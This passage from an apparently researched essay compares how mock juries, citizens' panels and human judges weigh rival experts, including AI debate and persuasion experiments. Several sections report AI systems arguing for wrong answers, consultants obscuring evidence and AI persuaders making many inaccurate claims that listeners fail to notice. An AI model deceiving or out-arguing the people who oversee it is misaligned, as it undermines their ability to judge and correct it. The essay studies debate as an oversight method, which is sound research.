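| | Weak | 4.88 | 4.36 |

Jurors who had heard a lawyer explain the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before discussion. Discussion then widened the gap from 0.07 points to 1.55, as jurors came to trust the weak expert less and the strong one more. In the other juries, the weak expert started slightly ahead and ended only 0.40 points behind. Jurors seem to have needed both the lawyer's criticism and the chance to discuss it.

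Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed unanimously on the verdict that fitted the stronger science. About a fifth failed to agree within half an hour, so roughly as many must have agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. This resembles the coin toss that Brewer predicted, but it's hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers. On a 22-point scale of confidence in the correct verdict, they averaged about 17 after deliberating, well above the midpoint of 11.5. Salerno and colleagues don't explain why so many juries reached the wrong verdict when jurors, on average, leaned towards the correct one.

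In the transcripts, about 80% of jurors' comments on the experts concerned the substance of the testimony, and only 14% concerned things like credentials, pay or manner. Unexpectedly, juries that made proportionally more comments of the second kind were more likely to reach the correct verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favoured the strong expert used these simpler points to persuade other jurors who hadn't followed the science.

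With only 32 juries, the statistical evidence for this pattern is weak (p = 0.048, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero). If the explanation is right, some jurors reached the correct verdict for irrelevant reasons, since the experts' credentials and pay were about the same. Outside the laboratory, the same tactic could help the wrong side, because the expert with the weaker study may have the better CV.

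A lawyer's criticism doesn't always help, either. In Kovera's work, scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors notice a missing control group but not an unreliable psychological test. Lawyers may also miss the flaw themselves. When Kovera and her colleagues gave lawyers the harassment study, 95% said they would try to have it excluded, whatever its quality, and they questioned the validity of the good version as often as the flawed ones.

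### Notes, questions and checklists

In 1993 the Arizona judge Michael Dann argued that a trial should be more like a good lesson, in which jurors can take notes and ask questions. He, Hans and others later tested such aids in a mock trial about hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt. Two experts disagreed about the hairs' mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and share with maternal relatives. The researchers varied whether jurors could take notes, ask the experts questions, use a notebook containing the experts' slides and a glossary, or follow a checklist that guided them through the decision.

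Jurors who had the notebook or the checklist understood the evidence better. Taking notes and asking questions made no difference, though Hans says both often help in other research. The trial lasted only an hour, so jurors may have had little to forget. Deliberation also improved understanding, especially among jurors with less formal education, who had understood less at first. Jurors who worried more about the dangers of science understood the evidence less well, but high hopes for science had no such link.

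A checklist could help most with probabilities. Suppose an expert says that 1% of people would match the DNA in the hairs. People tend to conclude that there is a 99% chance the defendant is guilty, a mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. If 10,000 other people could equally well have left the hairs, about 100 of them would match too. The chance that the hairs are the defendant's is then only about 1%. If other evidence has narrowed the field to the defendant and nine others, the expected number of other matches is 0.09, and the chance is 1 ÷ 1.09, or about 92%. The chance depends on the other evidence as well as the DNA, so jurors need a format that makes them combine the two. Hans and her colleagues recommend tables for this.

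Courts can also teach jurors before the experts testify. A small study found that a video about the patent system greatly increased jurors' knowledge. Some patent lawyers objected that the video favoured the patent office's point of view. Organisers of mini-publics face the same complaint about their briefing papers. In both cases, better test scores don't show that the material was fair.

Some reformers would instead choose jurors for their education. Hans and Michael Saks advise against this. Educated people understand scientific evidence better, but knowledge can also make people better at defending what they already believe. In a study of attitudes to climate change, the more scientifically literate participants were more biased in how they evaluated the evidence.

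### Neutral experts and experts who testify together

American federal judges can appoint an expert, although they seldom do. Such a witness could serve much the same role as Oregon's background presenters, but jurors might defer to someone the judge had chosen. Researchers could test whether a court-appointed expert helps jurors judge the evidence or just leads them to defer, but they would need to give the expert a flawed study in some of the trials. If the expert were always right, a high rate of agreement would reveal little about which was happening.

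Australian courts often hear opposing experts together, a practice lawyers call "hot-tubbing". Butt explains in *Concurrent Expert Evidence in the United States* that the experts may first meet without the judge or jury to work out where they agree and disagree, and write a joint report. They then testify together, usually with the judge moderating. This should make it harder for an expert to avoid an awkward point, because another expert who understands it is sitting alongside.

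There is little evidence about how it affects laypeople. The Civil Jury Project's *Back to Back Experts Fact Sheet* (2016) notes that Australian courts don't use it in jury trials and that no American studies of its use were available. Judges' enthusiasm for it is therefore a poor guide to how a jury or citizens' panel would respond to it.

Joint testimony also doesn't seem to make experts less partisan. *Testing the waters* (Perillo, Perillo and colleagues, 2021) followed experts from the time a side approached them until they testified. Those who initially favoured the prosecution or the defence showed the same loyalty whether they testified together or separately. Joint testimony could still help listeners compare the experts, as Roberts and Lightbody observed in several policy projects. Diamond expects a similar benefit if courts simply schedule opposing experts back to back instead of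 days or weeks apart.

### From the courtroom to the policy panel

A jury has a narrower task than most mini-publics, and several of the differences affect how members respond to conflicting experts.

| | Court jury | Policy panel |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | The law sets it: in a civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not | Usually none, though members often treat the status quo as the default |
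| Control of witnesses | Each side chooses its own, and the judge can exclude some | Organisers choose, sometimes with help from members |
| Questioning | Lawyers cross-examine, and some courts allow jurors' questions | Members ask questions, often through a facilitator |
| Time | As long as the trial lasts, often only a few days | From a weekend to several months of weekends |
| Result | A verdict for one side, often unanimous | Recommendations, which can combine both sides' views or leave a question open |

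Policy panels probably share jurors' difficulty with flawed research, since their members come from the same public. Panel members may be somewhat better educated, as the Finnish volunteers were, but the judges in Kovera's experiment had law degrees and still missed the flaws.

Pointing out a specific flaw should also help panel members, as it helps jurors, but many panels don't let anyone do it, especially where facilitators ask the questions. Organisers could ask each expert to identify the most serious weakness in the other's evidence, then let both discuss it in front of the members. Jones and Kovera's result suggests showing the weakness visually and explaining how it affects the conclusion.

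If jurors doubt both experts in a case like the Roundup lawsuits, the plaintiff should lose, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A citizens' panel has no such rule. Organisers could ask members to decide before the hearings what should happen if the evidence remains inconclusive, so that they don't favour the status quo by default.

Scepticism also makes more sense in court, where each side picks experts to help it win. Panel organisers can look for specialists who represent the main views in a field, and members who treated these experts as hired witnesses would disregard useful evidence.

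A typical mock trial takes an hour or two, while an assembly can return to a disputed study weeks later and call another witness, so it is hard to predict how large any of these effects would be in an assembly. Longer discussion may not help. In Salerno and colleagues' experiment, juries that made more comments were less likely to reach the correct verdict. But the researchers hadn't planned to test this, and juries that disagree from the start naturally talk for longer, so the result doesn't show that panels should talk less.

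Researchers can't check a policy panel's conclusions against a judge's, as they can with a jury's, because the panel has no judge and its question often has no single correct answer. A panel might adapt the special verdict, in which jurors answer specific questions instead of only saying who wins, to record its factual beliefs separately from its recommendations. The questions would need careful wording. In a groundwater pollution case that Hans takes from Lempert, jurors asked the judge to explain a question on their verdict form and received a confusing reply. They guessed at the meaning and gave inconsistent answers, and a court overturned their verdict.

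## Experiments in which people judge arguments made by AI systems

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who doesn't know the answer decides which is right. Researchers ask questions whose answers they already know, so they can check the judge's decision. The judge's position is similar to that of an official whose AI advisors disagree, although most of the experiments had a different purpose.

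Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems in 2018 as a way to train systems that know more than their human supervisors. If people reward a system whenever it convinces them, it may learn to sound right without being right. An equally capable opponent that is rewarded for exposing mistakes should make that less likely. This depends on the assumption that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one, which much of the later research tests.

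### A debate, step by step

Early experiments often found that debate did no better than simple alternatives, as *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had more success with longer debates. Most of their debaters were students from New York University's debating team, who stood in for future AI systems. Each debate went like this:

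1. The researchers chose a hard question about a science fiction story of roughly 5,000 words, with one right answer and one plausible wrong one.
2. They assigned each debater an answer at random. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't.
3. The judge said how probable each answer seemed, which was nearly always about 50%.
4. The debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could have 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Software marked the quotations as genuine.
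5. After each round, the judge could ask questions, revised the probabilities, and chose whether to continue.
6. When the judge stopped, the latest probabilities became the verdict, and everyone learned the right answer.

The judge's score was

log₂ p − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who put 90% on the right answer lost 0.15 points, while one who put 90% on the wrong answer lost 3.32, before the small charge for extra rounds. Judges therefore did best by reporting what they really believed. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer.

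Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. They assign the expert the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. In this experiment the expert could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so judges could read as much in each round as they would in a debate.

In Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the consultant had no opponent. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, and more skilled consultants to obscure evidence more often. But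 when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for an opponent to make a difference.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used AI debaters and the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. When the judges were AI systems, more persuasive arguments made verdicts more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancies.

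In both experiments, judges who couldn't read the story could be sure that a marked quotation came from it. The Oregon panel members wanted the same assurance when they asked for a hard copy of the state's agreements with the tribes. A policy dispute rarely depends on what one short text contains, so 88% is probably close to a best case.

### Judges who already had opinions about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which the judges already had opinions. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims from a set of 121 were true or false, and experts had already checked these claims against journal articles. Having mainstream views didn't guarantee a right answer. For example, someone who strongly supports masks might resist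 the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones.

The model GPT-4o played both debaters and, in other sessions, the lone consultant. It could cite reference sources. A session had three rounds, in which judges could ask questions, and took about 11 minutes. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each kind and compared judges' answers before and after:

| Judges' prior views | Debate: right before | Debate: right after | Consultancy: right before | Consultancy: right after |
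|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not statistically significant). That difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. It may also be due to chance, because the researchers' own test for it gave a p-value of 0.13.

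Mainstream judges were especially likely to abandon a right answer after hearing from a lone consultant, switching from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. This is good evidence that including an opponent helps people who start out right stay right. It also suggests that general knowledge of the scientific consensus gives people little protection against a fluent argument about a particular study.

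Debate also improved calibration, meaning how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. The researchers used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claims to be 50% confident scores 0.25. After consultancies, in which they heard one advisor, judges scored 0.335, worse than if they had always claimed 50%. After debates they scored 0.231, slightly better than that baseline, but those who said they were more than 80% sure were still clearly overconfident.

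### How often a lone advisor has to be right

Consultancy is a harsh comparison, because few people would keep an advisor that was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attaches this condition when it summarises debate's advantage. The COVID-19 results make it possible to estimate how much the condition matters. Adding up the published subgroups, judges ended up right in about 84% of the 218 sessions in which the consultant argued for the right answer, and in about 37% of the 230 in which it argued for the wrong one. If a single advisor is right with probability r, and judges respond to it as they did here, their accuracy is:

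0.84r + 0.37(1 − r)

This accuracy equals debate's 70% when the lone advisor is right about 70% of the time. Judges would therefore do better with a lone advisor that is right 80% of the time (about 75% accuracy) than with a debate. They would do better still if they knew the advisor's record and accepted all its answers. An official who could measure an advisor's reliability might not need a second advisor. But nobody can measure it on most policy questions, and an official who already has two conflicting recommendations still has to choose between them.

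The estimate is rough because the consultancies and debates didn't have exactly the same judges. The averages of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per participant imply that about 68 people judged consultancies and about 51 judged debates.

### When the judges talk to one another

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) note in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that existing debate experiments use one judge per debate. They also tested groups, some made up of people, some of one person and two AI models, and some of AI models only.

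The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. One asked whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had merely funded research and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with at most 100 words a turn. In a sample debate, the copy arguing that there had been a ban pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976, and its opponent replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

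The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They split each condition roughly evenly between people who started with a true general belief about the topic and people who started with a false one.

| What happened | People | Right before | Right after hearing the AI | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51% | 49% | |
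| Debate | 92 | 41% | 58% | |
| Debate, followed by a question on a related subject | 89 | 51% | 58% | |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 127 | 52% | 63% | 62% |
| Debate, then discussion between one person and two AI models | 105 | 50% | 54% | 57% |

These groups add up to 493 people, although the paper gives a total of 507. After correction for the number of tests, only the rise from 41% to 58% was statistically significant. In that condition, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and four moved the other way. This group had started well below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The two groups' final scores, 58% and 49%, are close enough that chance could explain the difference.

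Brewer expected a layperson choosing between equally credentialed experts to do no better than a coin toss. Random guessing would get at least 53 of 92 questions right about 9% of the time, so this one condition doesn't refute him. When everyone who answered the same question before and after a debate is pooled, 190 of their 324 answers before any discussion were right, or 59%. This accuracy is clearly better than chance, but an official would want it to be much higher before relying on the verdict.

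People discussed the debate in text chats of two to four participants and a coordinator, one of the researchers, who closed each chat after three to ten minutes. These short discussions raised participants' average confidence from 66% to 71% but did not make them more accurate. Six of the 127 people moved to the right answer during the discussion and seven moved to the wrong one.

In Salerno and colleagues' mock juries, discussion did help jurors tell strong science from weak once a lawyer had explained the flaws. They had up to half an hour and a full written or spoken case to work through. The Prolific participants had all just read the same 600 words on a subject they knew little about, so they had little to tell each other. Real panel members with different jobs and experience might have more to contribute, and they can call another witness.

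Carro and colleagues also combined answers by majority vote. They formed 72 groups of three after the fact from people who had read the same debate, so the groups never met. The majority was right in 43% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. They report this as a larger gain than the one from discussion, but people who discussed the debate started higher and finished at almost the same level, 62.2%. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time when each member is right 59% of the time, so the vote probably added about four points to the gain from the debate itself. Weighting votes by confidence raised the majority's accuracy from 62.5% to 65%, a difference of two groups.

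Discussion made some all-AI panels less accurate. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In panels of three that didn't need a consensus, the only model with the right answer abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only model with the wrong answer corrected it just 18% of the time. Accuracy rose from 58% to 64% during discussion in panels of seven that mixed different models and invented personalities. People might not behave like this, but a human panel that has to sign a unanimous report puts similar pressure on a lone dissenter.

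The researchers wrote the task's true and false statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. They sorted participants partly by their agreement with the claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs. A specialist could reasonably call that an exaggeration, since printed tissue is still far from being a working kidney. Such errors would add noise to the results but would not necessarily favour debate.

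### Persuasion without an opponent

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how far a single AI system can change someone's mind. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

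The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to world debating champions. The best performers in most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
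| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and later practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they still lost. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

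AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared almost at once, while an elite debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims did so less well (R² = 0.75). With so few groups, this can't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, but it is consistent with the result of limiting AI's speed and length.

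The listeners were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Both accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. This is the most worrying result for a panel that hears one AI advisor at a time, because members' sense of having learned something would not help them judge whether it was true.

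When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An advisor might therefore have much less influence on a panel that votes months after hearing the advice than on one that votes the same weekend.

### Why this doesn't predict the result of a contest

Every persuader in these experiments argued unopposed. A claim that works when nobody contradicts it may fail once an opponent explains what is wrong with it, and two strong persuaders may cancel each other out. Khan and colleagues found that greater persuasiveness lowered accuracy when the AI system argued alone but raised it when an equally persuasive copy argued back. AI is better than canvassers at changing minds, but that doesn't show whether people will pick the right one of two AI advisors.

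The debate experiments also limit the length of each turn, which removes AI's main advantage, its ability to make many claims. Debaters had 750 characters a turn in the first experiment, 150 words in the second, and 100 words in the one on science and technology. Without such limits, an advisor that made 37 claims in a conversation could leave its opponent no time to answer most of them. If judges count unanswered points, as Goldman suggested a novice might reasonably do, the advisor that makes more claims benefits even if many are false.

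A more persuasive advisor can win while wrong, even under equal limits. Suppose the odds that a judge sides with the right advisor are a to 1 when the two advisors are evenly matched. If the wrong advisor is s times as persuasive, meaning it would win s debates for every one it lost if the truth gave neither side an advantage, the odds become a ÷ s to 1. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters with the system used for chess players, which rests on the same idea. In all three experiments with AI debaters below, both sides used the same model, so the first column of figures gives the measured accuracy for evenly matched advisors. The other columns are calculated.

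| Experiment | Evenly matched | Wrong advisor twice as persuasive | Wrong advisor four times as persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (certified quotations) | 88% | 79% | 65% |
| Rahman and colleagues (cited sources) | 70% | 54% | 37% |
| Carro and colleagues (arguments alone) | 59% | 41% | 26% |

Judges who can check quotations still tend to reach the right answer despite a large difference in skill, but when they have only the arguments, a moderately more persuasive advisor makes them less accurate than chance. The three experiments also differ in their questions, judges and models, so the decline down the table doesn't prove that checking made the difference. It is consistent with the Oregon panels' experience that people judge best when they have something to look up. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* describes a related approach, in which AI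 systems work together to reduce a dispute to simpler points that a weak judge can verify.

Outside the laboratory, two advisors are unlikely to be evenly matched. One ministry may pay for a stronger model than another, or a company may tune its system on records of what has convinced officials before. The wrong advisor may also argue better than it did in these experiments, where researchers told one system to defend an answer it could often recognize as false. On questions of opinion, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect its title describes. If this also holds for questions of fact, an advisor that is sincerely mistaken would make a stronger case than one told to defend an answer it believes is false.

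AI advisors may also become harder to judge as they get stronger, even when they are equal to each other in ability. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared several ways of supervising a stronger AI system with a weaker one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. Khan and colleagues found that, with the same judge, debate succeeded more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since making a debater's arguments more convincing is only one way to make it more capable, but they leave it unclear whether AI advisors will become easier or harder to judge as they improve.

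### How a policy panel differs

The experiments leave out much of what a policy panel does, and some of the differences would help its members while others would hurt them:

- A session takes minutes, while a panel has days or months. Members can sleep on an argument, notice that an advisor has changed its story, and come back to it.
- Most of the judges decided alone, and the human groups that did talk had at most ten minutes.
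- Carro and colleagues told participants not to look anything up. A panel can ask a human specialist to check a disputed figure.
- The judges had little to lose. Panel members may try harder when a government has promised to respond to them, but they may also care more about which side wins.
- The researchers knew the right answer and could tell judges who had erred. Panel members who back the wrong forecast may not find out for decades, if ever, so they can't learn from their mistakes in the same way.
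- The questions had no value judgements in them. A panel deciding whether to store nuclear waste has to combine the better forecast with a view about what risks are acceptable.

Perhaps the largest difference is that every experiment assigned one debater to defend the truth, whereas two real advisors can both be wrong. If they share a model or training data, they may also share a mistake. For example, both might rely on an outdated estimate of what a reactor costs to build and spend the whole debate on how to finance the reactor. Neither would have any reason to question the estimate, so even a judge who followed every exchange closely would never hear that it was in doubt.

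## Proposals for lay panels over rival scientists and rival AI advisors

Plans for public contests between experts long predate AI advisors. In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later nicknamed the science court. Governments often have to act before scientists agree, and Kantrowitz thought ordinary advisory committees handled this badly because many members had already made up their minds and didn't answer to the public. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) describes his alternative, in which scientists would argue opposite sides before a panel of other scientists. These judges would publish their findings on the facts and leave moral and political questions to someone else.

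### The science court

In 1976 a task force under President Gerald Ford, with Kantrowitz as chair, worked out a procedure:

1. Interested groups offer to argue a case, and the court picks an advocate for each side, much as a government picks contractors.
2. Each side lists its factual claims, and the other side accepts or disputes each one.
3. The advocates argue about the disputed claims and cross-examine each other in front of scientists from neighbouring fields.
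4. The judges publish the claims that both sides accept, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which the evidence allows no finding.

The judges could say how many cancers a given dose of radiation would cause, but not how many would be acceptable in exchange for electricity. About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Virginia that September, and by January 1977 the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter replaced Ford within days, and the new White House had other priorities, according to *The Science Court* (Mazur, 1993), a memoir by a sociologist on the task force.

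The plan also had critics. The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which facts to put before the court already involves political values. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute has probably formed a view on it. The lawyer Abraham Sofaer thought adversarial hearings were suited to fairness but not to finding the truth. Others feared the court would issue official truths.

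An attempt to convene a science court in Minnesota in 1977 over a high-voltage power line failed. Banks (1980), in *The Science Court Proposal in Retrospect*, called the science court idea "profoundly naive". Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers protesting against the line and reported that health and safety weren't their main reasons. Casper later ran for office on the farmers' side, so he was hardly neutral. But if he was right, a ruling on the line's health effects wouldn't have ended the dispute.

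Mazur and Kantrowitz ran a few small trials at universities. In one, two scientists who thought power lines were dangerous listed their claims, and their opponents replied that the claims were too vague to test. The first pair rewrote the list, and the opponents found it much better. The two sides had appeared at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly. Mazur found that experts who compared their positions like this disagreed on fewer points than anyone had thought, and that nobody could settle the rest without new data. He concluded that the court needed only a referee, rather than judges, to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed on.

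Mazur's conclusion rests on thin evidence, because he supported the idea, refereed the power-line trial himself and stopped it before any judging. The lists still look useful, and they take little work to make. He also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side had to be pushed. The ministry or company that runs an AI advisor can likewise refuse to take part, even though the advisor itself can't.

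### Pamuk's citizen jury

In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political scientist Zeynep Pamuk revives the science court but replaces its scientist judges with a randomly selected jury of citizens. In a post for the blog Page 99 Test (2022), she calls the original elitist and technocratic and says that a court should consider facts and values together. She describes the procedure in the Democracy Paradox interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy* (2021). Citizens' groups would collect signatures to put a policy question on the agenda. Scientists on two sides would make their case and cross-examine each other, and the jury would question them, deliberate and pick one of the proposed policies. The government could reject the verdict, but would then have to run another science court.

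Pamuk wants the public to see scientific disagreement that advisory bodies usually keep private. In 1976, for example, Ford asked Congress for about $135 million to vaccinate Americans against a flu pandemic that never came, and neither Congress nor the public heard about the dissent on the committee that had recommended it. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she says that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American officials all told the public that masks didn't help, although scientists disagreed about the evidence. The officials reversed their advice in April 2020, and she thinks people would have accepted the change more easily if they had known about the disagreement.

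She adds that an open argument lets people see where scientists agree, since none of them claims that vaccines are useless. This holds only if the scientists who appear are typical of their field. If each side gets one place, a lone dissenter could get half the speaking time.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* also objects that many jurors would arrive with opinions and that legislators could ignore the verdict. Pamuk's rule about holding a second court only partly answers the objection about legislators, because a government could ignore the second verdict too. When Undark suggested that people who can't tell a virus from a bacterium can't judge a plan to fight disease, Pamuk agreed that scientific literacy would have to improve, though jurors wouldn't need doctorates.

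A single verdict on policy also mixes the jurors' factual beliefs with their values, which makes it hard to tell how well they judged the scientists. Mazur insists that separating facts from policy was easy in practice, and he may be right that people with opposite politics can agree to ask whether a leaking chemical dump made its neighbours ill. Casper points out that somebody still has to choose this question over others, which is consistent with Mazur's claim. The same jury could answer both factual and policy questions, provided it records the answers separately.

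### Temporary panels that vote and dissolve

In *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* (August 2026), Henry Tuttle proposes that temporary citizen juries make the binding decisions on laws. Each jury would hear the strongest competing cases, vote on one proposal and dissolve. Tuttle spent about thirty years in the casino business, where people constantly look for rules they can exploit. He argues that interested parties can study, court and wear down any permanent body. Experts, advocates and people who draft laws could stay in their posts because they would have no vote.

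For important questions, Tuttle would run several independent panels and add up their votes. If one panel of 11 splits 6–5 in favour of a law and a second backs it 11–0, the combined vote is 17–5. He also says that unexpected disagreement between panels may be a sign that something went wrong earlier, for example in how the cases reached them.

These two ideas conflict in his own example. If 17 supporters and five opponents were randomly split between two panels of 11, all five opponents would be on the same panel only about 3.5% of the time. Votes of 6–5 on one panel and 11–0 on the other are therefore the kind of disagreement that ought to prompt an investigation, and the 17–5 total doesn't show it. Panel members influence one another, so a gap like this could appear even if the hearings were sound, but organisers should still publish each panel's vote as well as the total.

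Tuttle has no trial results, and one reader told him that his eyes glazed over at the proposal's complexity. Tuttle accepts that the system won't replace a working democracy and suggests starting with a town of about 50,000 people. Although his proposal isn't about AI advisors, his argument for dissolving panels applies to them, because an advisor that appeared before the same members every month could learn which arguments persuade them.

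### Two AI advisors and a power station

Suppose officials must decide by June whether to let an old gas-fired power station close. They ask two AI advisors whether closing it would raise the risk of blackouts next winter. Advisor A estimates a 5% chance that the grid operator will have to cut off households if the station stays open and a 20% chance if it closes. Advisor B's estimates are 5% and 6%. The officials can't tell which advisor is right, so they convene lay panels. The design below combines findings from real panels, mock juries and debate experiments, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

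The dispute may be simpler than it looks. Say that demand reaches 10,000 megawatts on the coldest evenings. The old station supplies 800 megawatts, everything else in the country supplies 9,500, and undersea cables from neighbouring countries can bring in up to 1,000. Advisor A expects only 300 from the cables in a cold spell, because the neighbours will be cold too. Advisor B expects 900. If the station closes:

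- on A's figure, supply is 9,500 + 300 = 9,800, which is 200 short
- on B's figure, supply is 9,500 + 900 = 10,400, which leaves 400 to spare

Members mainly need to judge whether the cables would deliver at least half their capacity on such an evening, and they can look up what happened in past cold spells. A real study would simulate thousands of winters, but a panel that understood this calculation would know which assumption to question. The Oregon casino panel needed a similar simplification but did not get one.

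**Framing the question.** The officials' question has a trivial answer, because closing any power station raises the risk of blackouts at least slightly. A committee that includes the station's owner, consumer groups, environmentalists and the grid operator could agree to ask instead whether closure would raise the chance of cutting off households next winter by more than five percentage points. The committee should test the wording on a few outsiders, because the jurors in the groundwater case misread their question. Panel members would answer privately, as probabilities. These figures would be useful because Carro and colleagues found that judges who were very confident after an AI debate were more often right. Members would then say how much extra risk they would accept to close the station. Asking this second would keep their values separate from their forecasts, which the reports on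 GM food did not do.

The committee should publish which model each AI advisor runs on, who pays for it and what instructions it has. If both run on the same model, a second opinion adds little, and the officials should replace one of them. The advisors would exchange lists of claims, as in Mazur's trial, and then argue under equal word limits, since AI persuaders lost their advantage over people when researchers limited their output. Each would have to name the worst weakness in the other's evidence. A grid engineer and a third AI system would look for mistakes the advisors share, because both sides of a real dispute may be wrong, whereas debate experiments always assign one side the correct answer.

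**Sources and technical staff.** Members could open every document and data set an advisor cites. Two engineers, appointed by neither the ministry nor the AI companies, would check quotations and rerun calculations for them. *Scientists as Experts Serving the Court* distinguishes an appointed expert, who testifies and faces cross-examination, from a technical advisor, who assists a judge much as a law clerk does. The engineers should work in the open, as the appointed expert does, because members may defer to anyone the organisers present as neutral, and nobody gets a chance to correct an error made in a private conversation. Access to sources is among the better-supported parts of the design, since both the Oregon panels and the judges in Khan and colleagues' debates did well when they could check a text.

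Four panels of 24 members are better than one of 96, because a confident member or a poor facilitator can affect only one of them. Two panels would hear A first and two would hear B first, because the Finnish volunteers preferred whichever experts they heard second. Having two panels for each order makes it easier to distinguish an effect of order from a problem in one panel. One panel in each pair could also work with a different team of engineers. Even so, comparing 48 people with 48 would reliably detect only a large effect of speaking order, a difference of about 29 percentage points or more.

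The four panels will often disagree even if nothing has gone wrong. If each is right 75% of the time and they err independently, all four will agree in only about 32% of disputes. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work this out for larger groups. When 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers will be on each side about 61% of the time. But a narrow majority is less reliable. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 94% of cases overall but in only about 85% of those with an 8–6 vote.

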